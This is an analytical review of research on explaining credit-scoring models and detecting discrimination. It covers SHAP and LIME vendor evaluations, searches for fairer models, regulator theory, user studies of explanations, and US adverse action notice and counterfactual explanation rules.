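| SHAP, ranked by increase in risk | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random draw | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than chance and LIME did barely better. When the researchers "improved" the features LIME picked, the predicted risk rose slightly on average. On the logistic regression, LIME did much better and even beat SHAP on the perturbation test. This makes sense because LIME approximates a model with a straight line, and a logistic regression is already close to one.

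Results also depended on whether the tools took the sign of SHAP values into account. Some ranked features only by the size of their SHAP values, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. On the complex models, up to 24% of these tools' lookalikes were approved. A vendor's customer would not notice the problem from reading the explanations, since both versions list four features.

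Even the four features identified by the best tool explained only part of a complex model's decision. Improving those features got 15% of the refused applicants approved. Some of the refused applicants were far from the cut-off, and in a model with hundreds of features, no four have much effect on the decision.

### How often the tools agreed

Two tools that used the better version of SHAP had, on average, 2.4 of their four listed features in common on the logistic regression but only 1.8 on the complex models. For two LIME tools, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3. An applicant could therefore get largely different lists from two good tools that examined the same model.

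Much of this disagreement is harmless. For example, one tool might pick a person's average card balance and another the recent change in it. When the researchers sorted the features into 56 categories by content and loan type, agreement between the SHAP tools on the complex models rose to 2.1 out of four. It rose to 3.1 when they sorted by loan type alone, but that scheme has only four categories, so high agreement was almost inevitable.

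Changing the model affected the explanations more than changing the tool did. When SHAP was applied to the same person, at most 30% of the features it picked were the same for any two of the four models. The models may have learned different patterns, so this low overlap is not necessarily a fault. However, it means that an explanation of one lender's refusal is a poor guide to why another lender might refuse the same person.

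The companies found it even harder to suggest changes that would get a refused applicant approved within a year. They proposed an average of eight changes for the logistic regression, which would have got 80% of applicants approved, and 62 for XGBoost, which would have got only 36% approved. One company reached 98% approval, but with 235 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes and the stated reasons for refusal had no feature in common.

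### Finding the source of a disparity

In the fair-lending part of the evaluation, the companies listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap between White applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants. Some tools did this well, but others did no better than picking features at random.

The successful tools combined how strongly each feature was associated with group membership and how much the model relied on it. At the small lender, that approach would select moving house rather than income, as the SHAP breakdown by group did.

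Some of the unsuccessful tools measured only each feature's association with group membership, so they could attribute the gap between groups to a feature that the model hardly used. Others removed one feature at a time and measured how the gap changed. That approach probably works less well when features overlap, because the remaining features can supply the same information as the missing one.

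The best tools often agreed on at least five of the ten features, while the poor ones had almost none in common. But a lender with two tools can't rely on agreement alone, because two tools that make the same mistake will also agree.

### Removing features versus searching for a better model

Finding the source of a disparity matters legally because a lender whose model serves a legitimate business need can still lose a disparate-impact case if the other side shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have served that need. Lenders have traditionally looked for such alternatives by dropping or transforming the features that contribute most to the disparity. For example, many use the debt-to-income ratio instead of income alone.

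Blattner and colleagues asked the companies to recommend fairer versions of the models. Two of the responses suggested dropping certain features, which barely reduced the disparities and made the predictions substantially worse, even though some tools had correctly identified the sources of the gap. Automated searches did better, producing a range of models with smaller disparities and modestly lower accuracy. The improvement persisted on a second dataset with a different mix of applicants.

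In a workshop paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) explained how the searches worked.

- **Joint optimisation** adds the disparity to the quantity that training minimises. The program minimises the prediction error plus λ times the gap between the groups' average predictions, measured in standard deviations. With λ at zero it builds the ordinary model. Raising λ step by step gives a series of models, each with a smaller gap and usually a larger error.
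- **Adversarial debiasing** trains a second model to guess an applicant's group from the first model's predictions. The first model has to predict default while making that guess as hard as possible. One company combined this with joint optimisation.
- **A search over model settings** fits many models with different features and training settings, without using group membership at all. A separate compliance team can then measure the accuracy and disparity of each one.
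- **A search with a target** looks for the most accurate model whose adverse impact ratio reaches a chosen level. One company used this on its own model.

If the small lender tried every moving penalty from 0 to 20 points, it would find only three different outcomes, with adverse impact ratios of 0.69, 0.86 and 1. It would then compare how many defaults each version lets through. It wouldn't need an explanation of the original card for any of this.

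The ranking of the automated methods depended on the type of model and the measure of disparity, and none was best throughout. Most of these methods use group membership during training, although the finished model does not need it to score anyone. Some lenders worry that a court would call this disparate treatment. The third method avoids the problem by keeping group data out of the search. The companies made different choices partly because they read the law differently.

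The federal rule on equal credit opportunity has dropped disparate impact since the evaluation, so lenders now have less reason to run such searches.

### How far the results carry over to real lenders

The credit bureau had insisted on hiding the names of some features, so the vendors could not use their knowledge of lending to judge those features. They could do little with an unnamed feature except keep it or drop it, whereas someone who knew that it measured recent moves could ask whether it made sense or replace it with something better. The poor results from dropping features may therefore understate what an experienced lender could do by hand.

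The models were also simpler than the ones lenders use. The researchers built them with standard software and did not put them through the repeated fair-lending reviews a bank would conduct, so the models' disparities were probably larger than usual. A search may find less to improve in a model that a bank has already reviewed several times.

About 45% of the training records had no repayment outcome, mainly because a lender had refused the application. The companies left those records out, so their models were trained only on people whom earlier lenders had approved. The comparison of tools is still useful, but the true disparity among all applicants could be different.

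The tests also compare tools only with each other and with chance. A tool can beat a random draw of four features out of 652 and still miss the most important one. Finally, the researchers hid which company produced which result, so a bank choosing a product would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

An automated search helps a lender that wants a fairer model. A regulator, however, has to control a lender that may not care about fairness, using far less information than the lender has. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analysed this problem mathematically and then tested their answer on credit data.

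In their model, the lender wants accurate predictions, which means the smallest average squared error. The regulator also values accuracy but subtracts a penalty, λ times the gap between the two groups' average scores. The regulator knows the same facts about the population as the lender but can't take in a model with hundreds of inputs. All it sees is a summary, in the form of a linear regression of the model's scores on a few features. It may dictate the coefficients in that summary, and the lender is free to choose everything else. The lender's best response is

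permitted model = regulator's summary + (lender's preferred model − lender's summary).

The regulator therefore has to decide which features the summary should contain. Most explanation tools are designed to describe as much of a model's average behaviour as possible. At the small lender, income accounts for 79% of the variation in scores, so a regulator who could see only one feature would see income. But the regulator and the lender already agreed about income, and because the two groups have the same incomes, no rule about the income weight can narrow the gap.

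What they disagree about follows from the penalty. Write q(x) for the share of group A among applicants with features x, and q̄ for A's share of all applicants. The regulator's ideal score is

best prediction − λ × (q(x) − q̄) / (2q̄(1 − q̄)).

Half of the small lender's applicants belong to A, but only a quarter of the frequent movers do. The regulator would therefore add λ/2 points for frequent movers and subtract λ/3 for everyone else. The disagreement depends only on q(x), so the most useful features for the summary are those that best predict an applicant's group. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess called a summary that uses these features a targeted explainer. Here it would use moving house. If the regulator then required a coefficient of −5 instead of −15, the gap in mean scores would fall from 6 points to 2, and the approval rates would be 56% and 48%.

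They also asked when a regulator should ban complex models. If both options use the same summary features, a ban is better only when the disagreement is harder to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. That could happen if the regulator cares a lot about the gap and no short list of features predicts group membership well. In credit, predicting default takes many features, while a few may capture most of the disagreement.

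### The theory on lending data

To test this, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess used data on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 features for each person. The lender's complex model was XGBoost, and the summaries had five features. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in mean score (points) | Squared error |
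|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Linear, five features only | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Both summaries gave the regulator a smaller gap and more accurate predictions than the five-feature model did. The general summary consisted mostly of features about missed payments and debt collection, which predict default well. The targeted one included a person's average card limit and whether they usually paid off their balance, which differ more between the groups. When the regulator's concern was instead losses in a recession, the two kinds of summary worked about equally well, because both included features related to past credit trouble.

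The zero disparity in the last row applies only to one cut-off. The groups' average scores still differ by four points, so a gap could reappear if the lender moved the cut-off or used the scores to set interest rates.

The comparison is also weaker evidence against simple models than it appears, because most of the lost accuracy came from using only five features, not from using a linear model. In the same paper, a linear model with all 518 features had an error of 0.0959, close to XGBoost's 0.0934. A regression on a commercial credit score alone had an error of 0.1031, which beats the five-feature model and equals the targeted one. A table of 518 weights is hardly readable, so Rudin's case for readable models depends on whether models with more than 5 features but far fewer than 518 can be both accurate and readable.

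A five-feature summary succeeds even though dropping features hardly helps, because the two approaches treat correlated features differently. If the small lender deletes moving house and refits its card, renting can take over the full penalty of 15 points. The regulator's summary is a regression on moving house, so it would also pick up a penalty on renting, since the people who move house also rent. Requiring a coefficient of −5 therefore limits the penalties on moving and renting together.

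This protection depends on the overlap. A lender that wanted to exclude group B could penalise some other feature that is common in B but only weakly related to the five in the summary. The theory assumes that the lender is merely indifferent to the gap and that the regulator knows enough about the population to work out its own ideal coefficients, which few regulators do.

### Equal outcomes for different reasons

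All these tests treat a disparity as a difference in scores or approvals. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) looked for models that produce similar results for two groups but apply different standards to each. Their measure, counterfactual explanation consistency, works in three steps.

1. The program pairs each applicant with the most similar member of the other group who had the same actual outcome. It compares only features that someone has judged financially relevant, such as income and debt.
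2. It computes feature attributions for both people with Integrated Gradients, using the same baseline for both.
3. It compares the proportions in the two sets of attributions. The score is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

A pair with the same decision but different attributions counts as hidden bias. On German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 applicants, an ordinary neural network had an average score of 0.56, and 68% of people had hidden bias. Adversarial debiasing reduced the gap in error rates between men and women from 21 points to about 14 but left the score at 0.56. Popoola and Sheppard then added their own measure to the training objective, which lowered the score to 0.21 and the share with hidden bias to 17%. On US mortgage records from 2024, the same change lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.16.

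These results support the claim that making outcomes more equal does not make attributions more equal. They are weaker evidence that the ordinary models applied different standards to different groups. For example, the small lender approves two applicants in the top income band, one from group A who rarely moves and one from group B who moves often. Relative to the average applicant, income adds 20 points for each of them, and how often they move adds 6 for the first and subtracts 9 for the second. If the program matched them on income, this pair would score 0.35, almost the same as the ordinary model's average on the mortgage data, even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

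Popoola and Sheppard acknowledged that differences between the matched people can produce a positive score even when a model treats the groups identically, but argued that better matches limit the problem. However, matching on financial features does not control for the other features, which are the most likely proxies. The score may therefore reveal that a model relies on a proxy, but US law does not treat every use of a proxy as disparate treatment.

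The improvement on German Credit may also have come from the model approving everybody. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model only for accuracy and consistent attributions, and the gap in error rates fell to exactly zero. They took this as a sign that consistent reasoning leads to equal outcomes. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of approved people who are good risks with the share of good risks who get approved, was 0.8235. In this dataset, 70% of applicants are good risks, so a model that approves everybody gets the same score, 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.8235. Approving everybody closes any gap in error rates, but no lender could use such a model.

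The mortgage results need a similar check. The ordinary mortgage model had an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.871 for the best of FinRegLab's four models. Real lending decisions are rarely as predictable as an AUC of 0.998 implies, so one of the inputs may have revealed the outcome.

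## Whether people can spot unfairness from an explanation

FinRegLab's tests scored explanations by computer. A lender that counts on explanations to catch discrimination also needs people to read them and draw the right conclusion. Researchers study this by showing people a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and recording how they respond. In some experiments, they ask people whether a decision felt fair. In others, they build a bias into the model and check whether people notice it, or whether they then make fairer decisions themselves. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. For example, if an explanation reassures readers about a biased model, they rate it as fairer but are less likely to notice the bias.

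### How explanation style affects perceived fairness

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or a cheap insurance rate. They explained the refusals in four styles, which the small lender could use to explain a refusal to a frequent mover in income band 3.

| Style | What the small lender might write |
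|---|---|
| Input influence | Your frequent moves counted heavily against you. |
| Sensitivity | With an income one band higher, you would have got the loan. |
| Case-based | A past customer with your income who also moved often did not repay. |
| Demographic | We approve 20% of people who move often. |

In an online experiment, 325 British adults each saw one style of explanation, or none, for a series of cases and rated statements such as "The decision-making process was fair". With a couple of exceptions, the style made no significant difference. Ratings did differ among another 65 people, who saw all four styles applied to the same applicant. They rated case-based explanations lowest, particularly compared with the sensitivity style. In interviews with 19 people, some objected to any judgement based on what other customers had done, whatever the style. Most refused applicants get one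 explanation from one lender, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to their reactions, although people who apply to several lenders may compare explanations.

These cases did not come from a real model, so there was no bias to find. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four explanation styles with a working model that predicted reoffending in Broward County and took race as an input. The researchers recruited 160 American workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half of them judged a model that counted being African-American against a defendant, and half judged a version whose training data had been adjusted, which almost removed this effect. Each person rated the fairness of six predictions. Two of the six were drawn from cases in which the original model's prediction would have changed if the defendant's race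 had been different.

People rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and the borderline cases as less fair than the rest, so their ratings did track a real flaw. The sensitivity style showed this flaw most directly, because it told readers that a defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been "Caucasian". But this lowered ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of participants were neutral or thought it fair, and they did not rate the original model any lower. Each combination of model and style had only about 20 participants, and this pattern became significant only after Dodge and colleagues added people's prior attitudes to the analysis, so it needs repeating on a larger sample.

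### A bias that readers notice and one they miss

Race was an open input in that experiment, whereas lenders' models more often discriminate through proxies. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared the two situations. They took loan records from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, assigned so that women repaid late more often. One model used gender as an input. Another instead used the borrower's college, which was sometimes a women's college.

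The 350 American participants saw the model's prediction for each of ten applicants, then predicted for themselves whether that applicant would repay on time. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so the women's rate was 0.67 times the men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

When gender was one of the bars, people who saw the chart rated the model as less fair than people who did not. When college replaced gender, the chart did not affect the ratings. In both cases, seeing the chart led people to approve fewer women, while their approvals of men did not change significantly. People who saw the gender chart were therefore more likely both to notice the bias and to follow it. Their accuracy also rose, but the researchers had made gender predictive of late repayment, so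 following the model's bias tended to produce correct decisions.

After participants had judged the first ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model had failed the 80% rule. Some participants in the college condition also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table gives the statistically significant effects, and its results for the college model are for participants who received both pieces of information.

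| What the researchers added | Gender model: noticing | Gender model: equal approvals | College model: noticing | College model: equal approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Better | Worse | No change | Worse |
| Disclosures, without charts | No change | No change | Better | No change |
| Disclosures, for people who had charts | No change | No change | Better | Better |
| Charts and disclosures together | Better | No change | Better | No change |

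The last row compares people who had the charts and all the disclosures with people who had neither. Telling people about the bias roughly undid the harm the charts had done to equality, but did not make decisions more equal than they were without charts or disclosures. In every condition, people's decisions were still more equal than the model's own predictions.

### Why people overlook a proxy

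Most people believe that a lender should not consider gender, so a bar labelled "gender" is enough to alarm them. To object to a bar labelled "Bryn Mawr College", they have to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college and suspect that the model marks down other women's colleges too. After the first disclosure, one participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues thought that Bryn Mawr might be a women's college, but did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

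A proxy also tends to have an innocent explanation. Participants without charts relied on their own opinions of the colleges, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". Participants with charts trusted the model and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. Someone reading the small lender's explanations could just as easily decide that people who move often are unreliable.

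Closer attention would not fully solve the problem. At the small lender, a frequent mover's chart would look the same in groups A and B, and nobody could tell from it that such charts are more common in B.

People can also be wrong to be alarmed when a system openly uses group membership, since a lender may use it to avoid penalizing one group without justification.

### Whether reviewers correct the right decisions

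A reviewer who distrusts a model can override it, but this helps applicants only if the reviewer overrides the decisions the model got wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 laypeople to judge whether 14 short biographies described professors or teachers, and paid a bonus for correct answers. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography. It got six wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

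All participants got the same recommendations, but the explanations differed. For one group, LIME highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty". A second group saw highlights from a model that relied on words associated with gender, such as "husband", and a third saw no highlights.

People who saw gendered words rated the system as less fair and overrode it most often. They labelled more women as professors, and the gaps in error rates between men and women shrank. But they were as likely to override correct recommendations as wrong ones, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. For example, if a reviewer changes two women's labels from teacher to professor and is right about one, fewer women professors are mislabelled as teachers, but the total number of errors stays the same.

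| | AI alone | After two overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors called teachers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Men professors called teachers | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Women teachers called professors | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Men teachers called professors | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Correct answers | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The gap for professors falls from 75 points to 50 and the gap for teachers from 75 to 42, but the number of mistakes stays the same. Whether this counts as progress depends on the purpose. The errors are spread more evenly, but a woman the reviewer wrongly relabelled is no better understood than one the system misclassified.

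Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. People considered the system fairer and accepted more of its stereotyped errors, so the gaps widened. The recommendations were the same ones that the other readers had distrusted, but the reasons given for them seemed more legitimate. A lender could produce the same effect, deliberately or not, by showing its reviewers only features that sound relevant to credit.

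### The UK regulator's experiment

The largest of these experiments comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Two decisions were correct and three were mistaken refusals. The experiment studied errors and did not involve protected groups, but two of the errors resemble a proxy problem because the algorithm correctly applied a bad rule.

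The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. A second showed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. A third combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule. The table omits the second, whose results were mostly close to those of the third.

| Mistaken refusal | List of data | Combined explanation | Combined, plus exact rule |
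|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm had wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| It looked only at debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000 | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| It failed to consider an income of £280,000 | 51% | 36% | 31% |

*Share of participants who challenged the refusal*

At least 83% of people in each group that saw a fuller explanation could later name the most important feature, compared with 67% of those who saw the list of data. People who saw the fuller explanations were also more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision, but they were worse overall at recognising one. Belton and colleagues suggested that people who see an algorithm's logic may check whether it followed that logic and forget to ask whether the logic is sound. The fuller explanations also listed only the features that the algorithm had used, which may have drawn attention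 away from income, which it had ignored.

People caught the wrong data more easily because they could compare the explanation with the applicant's profile. For the other refusals, they had to rely on their own view of who is creditworthy, and a decision counted as "mistaken" if it disagreed with the researchers' predictions. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment also cannot show whether the list of data was better than no explanation.

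### What reviewers bring with them

Dodge and colleagues found that prior opinions about race affect how people read an explanation. Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, studied people's own decisions. They gave 140 laypeople a credit task and another 140 a parole task. Each task had ten people to judge. Participants made a decision, saw an AI recommendation and decided again. In the credit task, some worked with a system that approved 60% of men and 20% of women, and others with one that approved 40% of each. Half also saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

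These explanations had no significant effect on how fair people thought the system was, although in the credit task they made people override it more often. In both tasks, participants tended to see the system as fairer when its acceptance rates for men and women were similar to those in their own first decisions. They also overrode such a system less often. The researchers concluded that biased reviewers can turn fair recommendations into unfair decisions.

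The credit results do not quite establish that shared gender bias is the cause, because they rely on similarity in acceptance rates. If a person approves 80% of men and 80% of women and a system approves 40% of each, neither has a gender gap, but their acceptance rates are dissimilar. When Zipperling and colleagues compared the gender gaps themselves, similarity predicted perceived fairness only in the parole task. In the credit task, people may have thought a system fair when it was about as strict as they were, and with either explanation, a reviewer's high fairness rating is poor evidence that the system is fair.

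### Whether better design or training would help

The participants in these experiments were laypeople who judged a handful of cases with little preparation, which is a serious limitation. None of the experiments tested fair-lending specialists, who would know that a college or a postcode can stand in for a protected characteristic. The results are therefore better evidence about applicants and newly hired clerks than about a bank's compliance team.

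Explanations work fairly well when readers can check them against something, as they could with the wrong data in the British experiment, so it would make sense to show applicants the exact data the lender used about them. However, more detail made flaws in the logic harder to spot. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews experiments on AI advice more generally, found that explanations often failed to help people judge when to rely on the advice, and in many studies made them worse at it.

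The disclosures that Goyal and colleagues tried are the closest thing here to training, and they helped people notice the proxy. Some participants then forgot which colleges were women's colleges, but a label on the chart could fix that. A label would be less help to the participant who wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

But to write such a disclosure, someone must already have compared the model's approvals by gender and measured which features are linked to gender. A lender with those figures could change the model instead of leaving the problem to its reviewers. Goyal and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that an organisation using another company's model may be unable to change it. Warning its staff may then be the best option left.

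Even a well-trained reviewer who has noticed the bias must decide which refusals to reverse. If A's approvals stayed the same, the small lender would need to approve 28 more people from group B to reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.8. It has refused 320 members of B, and the explanations do not identify the 28 most likely to repay. Choosing people because they belong to B is disparate treatment. The reviewer could instead ignore the moving penalty for everyone, which would bring both groups to a 60% approval rate, but that changes the scorecard itself.

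## Reasons given to people who are refused

A refused applicant usually sees only their own decision, unlike a bank's reviewer, who sees many. In the United States, the applicant gets an adverse action notice, which lists the lender's main reasons for refusing credit or granting it on worse terms. These reasons are supposed to help people correct mistakes, improve their chances next time and notice discrimination, but a reason that helps with one of these can be useless for another.

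### What US lenders must disclose

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quoted a congressional report on the duty's purpose. Legislators hoped that refused applicants would learn, for example, that the problem was "their short residence in the area". The small lender's frequent movers are in much the same position.

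*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers how lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it can list its reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low. They must also describe factors that the lender actually used. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a clerk then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the clerk's assessment.

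Lenders must name a factor that counted against an applicant, such as the age of a car, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear. But they don't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, they can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. One of the CFPB's sample notices lists "type of occupation" as a reason, without stating which occupations score better or by how much.

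A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that relied on a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four or five factors that lowered it. That list cannot replace the lender's own reasons. For example, missed payments may have lowered a person's bureau score, while the lender refused the loan because of income.

### How a score becomes a reason

To decide which features counted most against an applicant, a lender has to compare that person with others. Regulation B's official interpretation allows the lender to choose the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or of all applicants. It also accepts other methods that produce similar results.

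Even a two-line scorecard can support different reasons for the same refusal. For example, a frequent mover in income band 1 gets 10 points for income and −15 for moving, while the small lender's pass mark is 20.

| Compared with | Average points: income | Average points: moving | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on moving | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who scored exactly 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 15 | Moving |
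| Applicants who scored 20 to 25 | 28 | −6 | 18 | 9 | Income |
| All applicants | 20 | −6 | 10 | 9 | Income |

The first reason changes because everyone who scored exactly 20 had rarely moved, while everyone who scored 25 was a frequent mover with a high income. The rule doesn't specify how far "slightly above" extends. With two features, the lender could list both, but with hundreds, the ranking determines which ones the applicant hears about. Barocas and colleagues added that it is unclear whether lenders use either suggested method.

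For a scorecard that adds up points, comparing an applicant's points with the average for all applicants gives the same figures as interventional SHAP. A complex model has no such points, so the lender needs SHAP or a similar tool to produce comparable figures. FinRegLab found large differences in how well vendors' tools did this.

The lender then has to put the feature into words, usually by matching it to a code with a standard phrase. The small lender's feature is how often people move, and the nearest familiar phrase is "length of residence". That phrase would be wrong for someone who moved five times and then stayed at one address for four years. They might think they need to stay longer, when the problem is the earlier moves.

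### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

The CFPB issued two circulars about such problems. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for a refusal. A lender that cannot explain its model well enough to write the notice would therefore have to find a way to explain it or stop using it for such decisions.

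The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms. If none of them fits, a lender must change the form or write in the real reason rather than tick the closest one. The CFPB thought that if an algorithm refused people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted low earnings. Likewise, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to disclose the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history".

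A vague reason can hide the use of a proxy for a protected characteristic. If a system marks down applicants in certain professions but the notice says only "income insufficient", an applicant has no reason to ask who works in those professions. The agency described the notices as a tool for preventing and identifying discrimination.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They had never been binding, and the official interpretation still requires accurate reasons. An applicant refused over their profession could therefore still argue that "income insufficient" was the wrong reason. But lenders have lost the agency's clearest statement of how specific their reasons need to be when a model uses unfamiliar data.

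### One notice and many

A reason can be specific and accurate and still conceal a proxy. In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records, which lenders use to assess applicants, can serve as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). "Rental history" would seem a natural reason to most people who received it. PYMNTS also reported that if the record came from a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it. That helps applicants find errors in the record, but a record without errors can still be a proxy.

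When the small lender refuses a frequent mover in band 3, the notice correctly lists frequent moves as a reason, since the applicant would have passed without the penalty for moving often. But the notice looks the same for applicants in groups A and B, as does a chart of feature attributions.

The pattern appears when somebody sorts all 560 notices by group. The table uses the comparison with all applicants to pick the first reason.

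| First reason | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 200 | 200 |
| Frequent moves | 40 | 120 |
| All refusals | 240 | 320 |

Frequent moving is the deciding reason for 17% of refusals in group A and 38% in group B. Group B has 80 more refusals than group A and each group has 500 applicants, so the gap in approval rates is 16 points.

This works neatly because the chosen comparison happens to list moving first only for people who would have passed without the penalty. If the lender compared applicants with those who scored exactly 20, moving would come first on 60 notices in group A and 180 in group B. Anyone counting those notices would attribute a gap of 24 points to moving, which is larger than the real gap. The extra 80 notices would go to frequent movers in band 1, whose income was too low for a loan anyway. The accuracy of such a count therefore depends on how the reasons are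 chosen, and anyone comparing two lenders would need to know that both used the same method.

Few people can compare the notices sent to different groups. The lender has all the notices but often doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to, and applicants rarely see anyone else's notice. A consumer organisation could collect some, but it would need about 70 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the small lender's at the usual 5% significance level, and many more to detect a smaller one. The people who send in their notices may also be unrepresentative, since someone who finds a reason absurd is more likely to complain about it.

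The count also leaves open whether the lender was justified in penalising moves, which matters wherever disparate-impact law still applies.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been one band higher". Unlike a US notice, such an explanation includes the size and direction of the change that would have reversed the decision. The lender can produce one by running the model on altered versions of the applicant's data, without publishing the model or knowing what causes people to default.

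Many changes would get most people approved, so the usual approach is to look for the smallest. A program searches among the altered applicants x′ whom the model would approve for the one that minimises

distance = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the applicant's actual value for feature j, and MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. Dividing by MADⱼ puts features such as income in dollars and employment in years on a common scale.

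That scale comes from the lender's data and doesn't reflect how hard each change would be for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues imagined two lenders, one whose data equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income and one whose data equate it with $10,000. Suppose someone could qualify at either lender with $8,000 more income or one more year in their job. Each lender would recommend the change that is smaller on its own scale, so the first would recommend the extra year and the second the extra income, although the applicant's options are the same at both. A better scale would measure how much money, time or effort each change would take. But that varies from person to person, and a lender could learn it only by asking about matters such as health and family, which many applicants would rather keep private.

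### When the advice goes wrong

Recourse is a refused person's ability to get a better decision by changing something within their power. A counterfactual explanation offers recourse only if the person can make the change it describes and the lender then approves them. Barocas and colleagues identified several ways this can fail.

People raise their income through actions such as changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting for a raise, and these actions can also change other features. A new job resets their length of employment, which may lower their score. Waiting for a raise lengthens it, so they may need less extra income than they were told. The small lender could mislead people in a similar way. Someone in income band 1 who rarely moves has 10 points and would get the loan if they were one band higher. If they take a better-paid job in another city and the move makes them a frequent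 mover, their score becomes 20 − 15 = 5, which is further from approval than before. The lender told them only about income and didn't warn them about what to leave unchanged.

Partial progress can also hurt an applicant's chances. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant could stay too long. Monotonicity constraints prevent this by forcing the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises, but they don't help if the lender retrains its model while the applicant is still working on the change. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that a person who does what it recommends gets the loan even if the model has changed.

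Most research on counterfactual explanations treats the outcome as a yes or a no, but lenders also set interest rates. If an explanation describes how to qualify for an expensive loan, the applicant may never learn how to qualify for a cheaper one. Unless someone sets a standard for which loan to describe, the lender decides, and it could choose the most profitable one.

Some researchers have proposed giving people several counterfactuals, or a tool that lets them try out changes themselves. Applicants could then use what they know about their own lives, but every answer reveals a little more of the model. The small lender's rule sorts people into only ten types, so ten questions would expose it completely. Lenders that want to keep their models secret have good reason not to offer such a tool.

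The conflict between helping an applicant and exposing discrimination is harder to solve. Advice about recourse should concentrate on what a person can change, but people cannot change many of the features that suggest discrimination. Barocas and colleagues warned that counterfactual explanations might conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and mislead people into thinking the outcome had been under their control.

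Applicants cannot undo past moves, so a small lender that wanted to give practical advice would write only about income. Every refused applicant could qualify with a high enough income, so all 560 explanations would recommend earning more. The number of notices citing frequent moves would fall from 160 to zero. Anyone sorting the explanations by reason would find no difference between the groups, although the rule and its approval rates had not changed.

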